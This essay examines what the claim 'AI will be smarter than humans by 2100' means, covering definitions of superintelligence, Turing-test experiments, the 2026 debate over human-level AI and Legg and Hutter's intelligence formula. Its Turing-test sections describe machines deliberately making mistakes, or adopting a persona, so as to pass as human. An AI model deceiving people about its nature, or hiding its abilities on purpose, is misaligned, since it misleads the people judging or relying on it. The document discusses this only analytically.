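# Will AI Be Smarter Than Humans by 2100? What the Claim Means and How It Could Be Tested

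## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks in which people use their minds, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. For almost as long as computers have existed, people have asked whether such machines will become smarter than humans, and many now ask whether this will happen by the end of this century. As it stands, the claim "AI will be smarter than humans by 2100" cannot turn out true or false, because "smarter than humans" is shorthand for a comparison and leaves most of it unstated.

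Checking the claim first requires specifying which humans the machine is compared with, which tasks they are compared on, what conditions apply (time, tools and cost), who judges the result, and what the deadline is.

Whether a machine is smarter than humans depends on which tasks are counted and which humans form the comparison class. A machine that beats every living mathematician at proving theorems but cannot run a shop is smarter than humans at mathematics, whichever humans one picks. If the tasks also include ordering stock, calming an angry customer and noticing that the milk has gone off, an ordinary shopkeeper beats it. If the machine improved until it ran a corner shop about as well as a beginner, it would match a typical adult, lose to an experienced retailer, and come nowhere near what a supermarket chain does with thousands of staff.

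The verdict also depends on the conditions of the test, the judge and the date. A machine might need a month and a million dollars of computing for a proof that a good mathematician finds in an afternoon, or it might fail in the shop only because nobody connected it to the till. Judging is easier in mathematics, where other mathematicians or a proof-checking program can go through an argument line by line, than in the shop, where an accountant looks at the profit, a customer at the service, and the machine's maker at the publicity. The date matters because a machine that fails in 2030 may succeed in 2070, and because people may change too. The people of 2100 may be better educated than people today, or may do all their thinking with AI's help, so a forecaster has to choose which people to compare the machine with.

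Money already depends on the choice of judge. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, says in its charter that it aims for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches a human across most mental tasks. The charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), a contract revised in October 2025 gave Microsoft first use of OpenAI's technology in products until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and required an independent panel of experts to verify that declaration. The charter's definition covers a range of tasks for the panel to consider, but it doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, and it doesn't mention cost.

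### Good's ultraintelligent machine and Bostrom's superintelligence

Most later definitions build on two. The first is from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". "Any man" includes the best chemist, the best poet and the best negotiator, so the machine has to beat every one of them in their own field to qualify.

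Good used the definition in an argument. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, takes this passage as the basic statement of the idea. However, the argument only requires a machine to surpass people at designing machines. A machine that was better than all engineers at designing AI but worse than people at poetry would not meet Good's definition, yet it could still start the process he described.

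The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the term that stuck, "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Among these fields he counts social skills, wisdom in general and creativity in science. "Practically" allows a few exceptions, whereas Good's definition allowed none. Bostrom also added social skills, so an AI that excels at mathematics but cannot calm a customer would not qualify. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he changed the wording to an intellect whose mental performance is far above that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". This version no longer mentions the best brains, which makes the comparison group vaguer, and it does not specify whose interest counts.

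Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence, although they do things that no individual can. He argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain; nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. This exclusion does not settle whether a superintelligence must outperform such groups, but the 1998 wording requires it to outperform only the best individuals. Bostrom put almost no limits on what a superintelligence could be made of. In *FAQ*, a list of answers to common questions from the same year, Bostrom (1998) even allowed a human brain with extra circuitry, which would meet his definition but which few people would describe as AI getting smarter than humans.

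Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, compare AI with groups as well as individuals. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "smarter-than-human" for AI that is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, even if the margin is small and it loses at a few tasks. It reserves "superintelligent" for AI that neither individuals nor real-world groups can compete with in any domain of practical importance.

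| Term | Which humans | Which tasks | By what margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | The cleverest person at each activity | All intellectual activities | Far |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom, 1998) | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom, 2014) | "Humans", not specified further | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly |
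| Smarter-than-human AI (Yudkowsky and Soares) | The smartest individuals | A wide range of difficult tasks | Clear overall, perhaps mild |
| Superintelligent AI (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Individuals and real-world groups | Every domain of practical importance | People cannot compete |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | "Humans", not specified further | Most economically valuable work | Any |

The table has no columns for conditions, judge or date because they would be nearly empty. Neither Good nor Bostrom said how long the machine may take, what it may cost to run, or who decides whether it has won. Later definitions, including Google DeepMind's and those used in surveys of AI experts, fill these gaps in different ways.

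Both men gave dates, but as forecasts separate from their definitions. Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. *I. J. Good*, a page on Boys Who Cried AI, an online record of such forecasts, lists that prediction as failed. Bostrom made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, which has not yet ended. Good's failed forecast is a reason for caution about dates, but it has no bearing on whether his definition was sensible.

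### How a language model produces text

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The systems at the centre of today's debate are artificial neural networks, though they run as software on computer chips. Most are language models.

A neural network of this kind is in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. After "The shop opens at nine and closes at", a model might give "five" a probability of 40%, "six" 30% and "purple" close to zero. A small program then picks one of the likely tokens, often with some randomness, adds it to the end and feeds the longer text back in. This repeats until the model produces a token that means "stop". A thousand-word essay takes more than a thousand rounds.

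Training sets the billions of numbers, which start out random. Engineers run huge amounts of text from books, websites and computer code through the network and have it predict each next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts every number slightly to make the real next token more probable. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook is easier for a system that has picked up some chemistry, so the numbers end up encoding a good deal besides grammar. Researchers still dispute how much they encode and in what form. A second round of training, on examples of good answers and people's ratings of the model's attempts, turns a system that only continues documents into one that follows instructions.

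Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. If asked for 17 times 24, a plain language model that answers at once has to produce the digits with a fixed amount of calculation for each token. A reasoning model first writes that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the two add up to 408. Each line becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so later steps can use earlier results. Developers train models to do this by giving them many problems with checkable answers, letting them make many attempts, and reinforcing whatever led to the correct ones. The written steps are called a chain of thought, but the name is a metaphor, and it takes separate evidence to show whether the steps accurately reflect the calculation inside the network.

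The five-part claim needs to specify the conditions under which a model is tested. A reasoning model can write a few lines before it answers or many pages, and writing more takes more time and money. Its operators can also give it a calculator, a search engine or a hundred attempts. The same model may pass a test with these resources and fail it without them, so a score means little unless we know what the model was allowed to use, just as a pupil's mark means little unless we know whether the exam was open-book.

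### The property and the test

Even a claim with all five parts in place needs a test, and a test is different from the property it measures. A French exam, for example, is a test of a pupil's command of French. It works because most pupils who do well on an hour of written questions could also ask for directions in Lyon. But someone who has memorised the answer sheet can get the same mark without knowing French, and a fluent speaker who never learned to write will fail.

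A machine's success at a task is always doubtful evidence of intelligence, because people established the link between the two by studying humans. Chess is the standard example. It long served as a stand-in for thinking, reasonably enough, since humans have to plan and concentrate to play it well. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through vast numbers of positions, and it could do nothing else. According to Scientific American, chess then promptly lost its standing in the discussion of intelligence. In the same article, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is reported as saying that people redefine "real intelligence" every time a machine meets the definition, in order to keep humans separate from machines.

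Hofstadter's charge is sometimes fair, but sometimes people drop a test because they have learned that it was a poor one. To tell the two cases apart, we can ask whether the critic can name something that the test was supposed to predict and that the machine still cannot do. Deep Blue's critics could do this easily, since it could not hold a conversation or read a newspaper. A critic who can name no such thing, and only feels that the machine's success should not count, has moved the goalposts. Writing down the test and the reasons for trusting it before the machine takes it would prevent most of these disputes.

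"Far smarter than the best humans" is a bolder claim than "as smart as a human", but it may be easier to judge because the margin is large. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that there was no exact day when computers reached human-level chess, but they had clearly reached it by the time they could crush the world champion. Putting a number on the margin is harder. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning of superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans. That figure has no unit, and no test gives a score that one could sensibly multiply by a thousand.

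### The American renaming of AI

Since September 2026, the word "superintelligence" has had a second meaning in the United States, as the federal government's term for artificial intelligence. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as “super intelligence”*, reported the proposed change on 22 September, the day President Donald Trump spoke at the United Nations General Assembly. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Its purpose, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of the same day, is to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal departments and agencies are to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

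The order justifies the new name by the abilities of the latest systems, but its definition does not depend on how capable a system is. As Giella reports, "Super Intelligence" covers whatever an existing statute already counts as artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that, for objectives people have set, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. That includes programs that suggest films or flag suspicious card payments. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), reads the order as changing the terminology but not the scope of federal law.

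A new legal definition may follow, because the order requires the president's science adviser to draft one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports a 60-day deadline, which passed on 28 November. Giella, writing on 6 December, still gives the borrowed definition.

Usage is currently mixed. The US standards agency's general page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence*, but it still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic California congressman, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier model that is near or past "the high bar of super intelligence", which is roughly the term's older meaning.

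Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for a level of ability that a machine either reaches or fails to reach, while the order uses it for a kind of machine, however well it performs. By the order's definition, superintelligence has existed for decades, so a forecast that it will exist by 2100 would already be true. When a survey, law or headline uses the word after September 2026, readers therefore need to check which meaning is intended before counting it as evidence about the claim.

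### Outperforming people and thinking

People arguing about the claim often conflate whether machines will outperform humans with whether machines think. The habit goes back at least to the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 paper on computers and thinking. Good (1962) observed in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that Turing was not concerned with metaphysics, because for his purposes he had defined "thinking" as the ability to answer questions as a human would, over a teleprinter. Under that definition, whether machines think is a question about performance. Many people reject the definition, and for them, whether a machine thinks remains an open question however well it answers.

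Good's and Bostrom's definitions concern only performance, and Bostrom said explicitly that his leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious. A machine might outperform every living scientist without thinking at all, while a mouse may well think in some way even though it is far less capable than a person.

The claim that AI will outperform humans and the claim that it will think also call for different evidence. Proofs, profits and test scores can help test the first claim, provided someone has specified the five parts of the comparison. The evidence needed for the second depends on what thinking is. If thinking is a matter of how a system arrives at its answers, researchers have to examine the process inside it. If thinking requires conscious experience, they have no agreed test. Even if no machine ever thinks, one could still outperform the best human experts by 2100.

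## Judging a machine by what it does

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) argued that if "machine" and "think" are defined by their ordinary use, then the way to find out whether machines think is to hold a Gallup poll, which is absurd. Rather than define the words himself, he replaced the question with one about a parlour game, which he considered closely related to the original and much less ambiguous.

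### The imitation game

In the first version of the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room, known only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, he has the machine play against a man. This is closer to the version researchers use today, in which a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

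Typing hides a player's looks and voice, which Turing thought irrelevant, but still lets the interrogator ask about almost any subject. In his examples, the interrogator asks the player to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, add two numbers and solve a chess problem.

Turing gave his main reason for trusting the game in a reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing answered that, taken to the extreme, this standard would prevent us from knowing that other people think, since we can't feel their thoughts. In practice we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He compared the game to an oral exam that tests whether a student understands a poem or has learnt it by rote. The examiner might ask whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's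 day" in the poem's first line. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call it an easy contrivance if a machine could keep giving good answers.

Passing the imitation game counts for much more than failing it. Turing accepted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet lose because it is so unlike human thought. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine plays well.

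### A forecast for the year 2000

Turing also made two predictions for the end of the twentieth century. The first was that computers with about a billion binary digits of storage (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Turing offered the 70% figure only as a forecast, as *Who are you?* (2026) notes, but people often take it for the pass mark. His second prediction was that educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

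No program had passed the test by 2000. The first results close to a pass came from a simpler two-player game, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online version in which OpenAI's GPT-4, with its best set of instructions, passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled repeat in which GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time.

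The three-player game is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person. Earlier language models had lost more than 90% of such games. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), a preprint, reported the first passes. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), a journal article, extended the experiment.

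They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had a split screen, with a person on one side and a machine on the other, and up to five minutes to message both. The machine's replies came after a short delay, so speed did not give it away. Some models received a basic instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, served as a check that interrogators were paying attention.

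The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Pure guessing would give 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific workers, 5 minutes | Prolific workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
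| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person 73% of the time. Five minutes may be too short, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of 15 minutes each, with 205 new Prolific participants. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time, which was only just distinguishable from guessing, but a machine needs only to tie with the human to pass. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) also reports a pass in a smaller three-player test in Finnish, which 36 people completed in May 2026.

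Turing's first prediction has therefore come true about a quarter of a century late, and on much bigger machines. LLaMa-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion adjustable numbers and needs more than a thousand times the storage he expected. His 30% threshold was also easier to reach than it sounds. ELIZA, which nobody thinks is intelligent, fooled 27% of the Prolific workers in the five-minute games.

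### What a pass measures

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic, but in the five-minute games only 12% of conversations included questions on knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Interrogators mostly cited style and the flow of the conversation as reasons for their verdicts. Some judged ELIZA human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which explains how a machine can be judged human more often than real people are.

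A pass also depends on how good the judge is. A machine may pass because its text is just like a person's, or because the judge misses the differences. To separate these explanations, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, collected answers by people, GPT-4 and GPT-5 to questions about short stories that turn on irony, deception or misunderstanding. They kept only correct answers and showed each of 3,824 people one pair, one by a human and one by an AI.

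A simple statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. People did much worse. On a scale where zero is guessing, they scored 0.77 when asked to pick GPT-5's answer and 0.27 when asked to pick the human's, while GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks. Many people still judged by length, which had helped identify GPT-4's answers but no longer helped with GPT-5's. Nobody had told the models to pass for human, so this was not quite Turing's game, but the results make it likely that some of the passes in San Diego reflect differences that the interrogators overlooked.

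Judges might catch the machine more often if they were experts in AI or psychology, or if they could talk for an hour or more, but Jones and Bergen left those tests to later research. The evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. Their 2023 study found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, caught the machine more often, and Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out the AI's answer. The later three-player experiments found no consistent effect of either knowledge about language models or chatbot use. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell real group discussions from generated ones and succeeded 61% of the time. Longer conversations did not significantly help them.

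### Why a pass cannot show that a machine is smarter

Even with perfect judges, the imitation game could not show that a machine is smarter than a human, because to pass, the machine has to hide anything it does better than people. When Turing considered the objection that an interrogator could unmask the machine with a few sums, he replied that it would "deliberately introduce mistakes". In his sample conversation, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764, then answers 105621 instead of 105721. Turing does not mention the error, so it may be a slip, but a machine trying to pass as human could make the same error on purpose.

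The persona had a similar effect in San Diego. According to the Jones and Bergen preprint, the model was instructed to write short replies as a 19-year-old without wide knowledge of the world. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it, though its abilities were the same in both cases. Interrogators were right unusually often when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something.

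Suppose one machine is about as able as an undergraduate and another is better than every living scientist. If both imitate a human well, both score 50%. A score of 70% would show only that the machine matched people's expectations of a human better than the real human did. Choosing a more impressive opponent does not help much. A machine competing against a Nobel laureate in physics would have to pass for one, and it would reveal itself by immediately solving a problem that no physicist can solve.

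Turing's oral exam avoids this flaw because the machine has no human opponent to imitate. The examiner can keep making the questions harder, and the machine has no reason to give weaker answers than it can. The best-known recent argument that AI has reached human level relies mostly on this more open kind of evidence.

### The claim that human-level AI has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen mentioned above) and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science, argue that it does. They use a common definition of general intelligence: the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They compare AI with individual people, few of whom are good at everything. By their standard,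 a system needs breadth, meaning abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. It does not need to be perfect, work like a brain or outdo humans.

Chen and colleagues use a method close to Turing's. We infer other people's understanding from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on a news site for philosophers, quotes their view that "the same applies to artificial systems". Philosophers call this reasoning an inference to the best explanation. For example, a doctor who sees a child with a fever, a cough and a particular rash concludes that the child has measles, because measles best explains all three. In the same way, Chen and colleagues take general intelligence to be the best explanation of a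 long record of varied successes.

They sort the record into three tiers, as Johnson describes in an account for the authors' university:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

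They hold that the leading models have reached the first two tiers. They do not require the third, since hardly any human would qualify.

Most of the commentary's answers to objections appeal to fairness. Critics point out that language models state falsehoods with confidence, and Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and biases too. Critics also object that models need far more examples than a child does, and the commentary answers that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year. Models do not set their own goals, but Chen and colleagues think an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even though it set no goals either. They answer the objection that models lack a body by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Critics also say that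 models have no picture of the world, and Chen and colleagues reply that having one only requires being able to predict what would happen if things were different.

The chess example is good if the question is how well a system performs now, though a slow learner may do badly when the rules change. The answer about bodies is weaker. As the philosopher Daniel Story commented on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it human-centred bias when critics bring up tasks that involve movement. Elisa Freschi, also commenting there, objected that models' errors differ in kind from human ones. This matters in practice because people have long experience of other people's mistakes and much less of models'.

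Turing's second prediction, that by the end of the twentieth century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, has not come true. People do say that a chatbot is "thinking" while they wait for it, but they might say the same of a slow computer. When four academics seriously claimed, 26 years after his deadline, that machines had human-level intelligence, others contradicted them within days.

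### The replies

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply in *Nature*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the definition of AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence that holds up in new situations, and that success on a fixed set of tests is a poor substitute.

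One of their reasons is that tests are easy to game. Developers train models on benchmark questions or close imitations of them, and the models may then do well on the test but worse in slightly different conditions. They cite medical models that kept answering correctly after researchers removed information needed to work out the answers, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. They also mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by using conversational tricks and exploiting the judges' gullibility. They add that if models were generally intelligent, the effects should be visible in the economy, and they cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years.

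Another reason is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Their example is a 1964 experiment in which the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds went on to sort pictures they had never seen, but this does not show that they had a concept of a person that they could reason with or use for anything else. Quattrociocchi and colleagues believe that language models pose the same problem on a larger scale, and point to a study in which models often rated news sources as people did but used different criteria.

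Chen and colleagues treat people and machines as black boxes and judge both by their outputs, but in a separate letter, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that only the human mind is a black box. Scientists do not fully understand how it works, and the concept of intelligence comes from observing it. Engineers built language models and know their operating principle, which is to predict the next token. Vannacci argues that this principle already explains what the models do, without any need to invoke intelligence. In his view, establishing AGI would require evidence that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

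This standard is too strict. A machine's behaviour always follows from its mechanism, so no machine whose makers understood it could qualify, yet Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle. People would still be intelligent if biologists explained the brain cell by cell. The phrase "predicts the next token" also leaves out most of what one would want to know, because it applies equally to a model that gets a physics problem right and to one that gets it wrong.

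Vannacci is right, though, that we know things about machines that should affect how we read their behaviour. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made this point more carefully in the comments on Daily Nous. A glance is normally enough to identify fruit in a shop, but it would not be enough if you knew that many people had been making convincing fakes. Likewise, it is reasonable to want more evidence from a machine than from a person who gives the same answers, because an inference to the best explanation should use everything we know about where the answers came from. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) goes further and calls the whole procedure circular, because engineers build language models to produce the outward signs of thought and then treat those signs as proof of thought.

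The fake-fruit argument is strong when the evidence is fluent conversation, because training on human text would produce fluency with or without understanding. It is much weaker for tasks where success doesn't depend on resembling a human, such as programming. Eryk Salvaggio himself grants that code either runs or doesn't.

### What has changed since the exchange

Later results have weakened several factual claims in the reply by Quattrociocchi and colleagues. When they wrote it, language models had solved a few of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They attributed this to quickly searching and recombining known techniques, and noted that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. Since then, AI systems have settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which generations of mathematicians had worked on, so a lack of earlier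 attempts no longer explains what AI has solved. The reply also says that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, but by late 2026 they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The studies of workplace tasks that it cites date from 2023 and describe much weaker systems.

The Turing test results have held up, but they support only the lowest tier of Chen and colleagues' case. The 15-minute games partly address the complaint about quick tricks. The complaint about gullible judges still has some basis, because participants in Zhao and colleagues' study missed so much.

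The same output never guarantees the same process. The pigeons illustrate this, but it is a point of logic, so no later result can refute it. How much it matters depends on the claim. Anyone who says that machines think as people do has to address it directly. If the claim is only that machines will outperform people, the point can be treated as a warning that success on familiar tasks may not carry over to new ones, which can be tested by setting new tasks. For example, a pigeon that sorts photographs fails when the task is to guess what the people in them are about to do.

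Chen and colleagues' argument, if it succeeds, shows only that machines have matched individual humans. The claim about 2100 is stronger and closer to their superhuman tier. The recent mathematics is a serious candidate for that tier, but it comes from one field, and their definition of general intelligence requires breadth as well as depth.

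## Intelligence as success across many tasks

Judging whether machines are smarter than people requires comparing them in many fields besides mathematics, so someone has to decide which fields count and how to combine the results. A long-standing view in AI research is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different situations. On this view, the smarter of two agents is the one with the higher total score. An agent here is anything that acts and gets results, such as a person, a dog or a program.

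Unlike the imitation game, this approach gives a machine credit for whatever it does better than people.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, turned the view into a formula. They reviewed dozens of definitions of intelligence by psychologists and other experts and concluded that the common core was an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

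An environment is anything that an agent can act in and get feedback from, such as a chess game or a job. At each turn, the environment gives the agent an observation and a number, called the reward, and the agent responds with an action. The reward shows the agent how well it is doing, so nobody has to explain the goal in words, which wouldn't work with a dog or most programs. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the guess is right, the agent keeps the coins. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess "one", which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

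The formula adds up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. A human pressing buttons counts.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, and **Σ** means "add up over all of them". Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, of which there are infinitely many.
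- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over good and bad luck. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total, so V is between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, in bits.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

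K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A trillion random digits almost certainly have very high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will print them. An environment is simple if a short program can describe how it behaves.

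Some weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many environments cannot all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. An intelligence test might ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its fifth is 58. People who answer 10 are using Occam's razor. An agent that does the same will do well in simple environments, which count more towards its score.

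The cap on total reward affects how much speed matters, because it forces each environment to spread its rewards over time in some particular way, which determines whether a slow start lowers an agent's score. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another spends 80 rounds experimenting, at 0.2 per round, and then earns 1.0 per round. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. The formula does not count how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that nobody would call a rat with human abilities smarter than a human just because its brain was smaller.

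Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is a single environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the best expected reward, but no computer can run it. Legg and Hutter did not know how humans would score, but thought they might do no better than some learning programs because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

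### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments. Real ones would be far more complex, but small numbers keep the arithmetic short.

| Environment | Complexity K | Weight | Human's reward | Machine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The human scores 0.6/4 + 0.9/16 + 0.9/256, or about 0.210. The machine scores 0.9/4 + 0.5/16 + 0.3/256, or about 0.257. The machine wins even though the human does better in two of the three environments and has a higher simple average, 0.8 against 0.57. The human's large lead in C adds only about 0.002 to its score.

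The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so measuring K requires choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer on which to count the program's bits. If that computer has a built-in command that is useful for simulating A, A's program will be short, but another computer might have a command that suits B.

Suppose that A takes 4 bits on that second computer and B takes 2. The human now scores 0.6/16 + 0.9/4 + 0.9/256, or about 0.266, and the machine scores 0.9/16 + 0.5/4 + 0.3/256, or about 0.182. The human now has the higher score, although neither has changed.

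### The choice of reference machine

The choice of reference machine matters in Legg and Hutter's formula because the formula uses K as an exponent. A change of two bits in K, as in the example, multiplies or divides a weight by four, and a change of ten bits does so by about a thousand. For many other purposes the choice hardly matters. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a suitable translation program, so switching computers changes K by at most the length of that program. A few hundred bits make little difference to something that takes billions of bits to describe.

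Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the order in which agents rank. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter imagined an environment in which reward depends only on the agent's first action. If the agent does what AIXI would do, it gets nothing forever, and any other action earns the maximum reward. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, so AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores close to zero. A similar choice of machine can make any program score close to the maximum, including one that does nothing. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had invented with Legg, is "entirely subjective".

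Trusting the formula only when one agent does at least as well as the other in every environment would keep the choice of weights from changing which one ranks higher. If the machine in the example had scored 0.95 in all three environments, the human could not have ranked higher under any weights. But Leike and Hutter also proved that, over all computable environments, no agent ever beats another in this way, because wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards the first one's choice and punishes the second one's.

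Defenders of the measure reply that the reference machines in these proofs are contrived. To give a do-nothing program a high score, someone has to build that program's behaviour into the reference machine. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, and Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. But it is hard to say which machines are natural. One researcher tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but the calculation had no stable solution. Requiring a short translation program to some trusted machine doesn't help either, because someone still has to choose the trusted machine.

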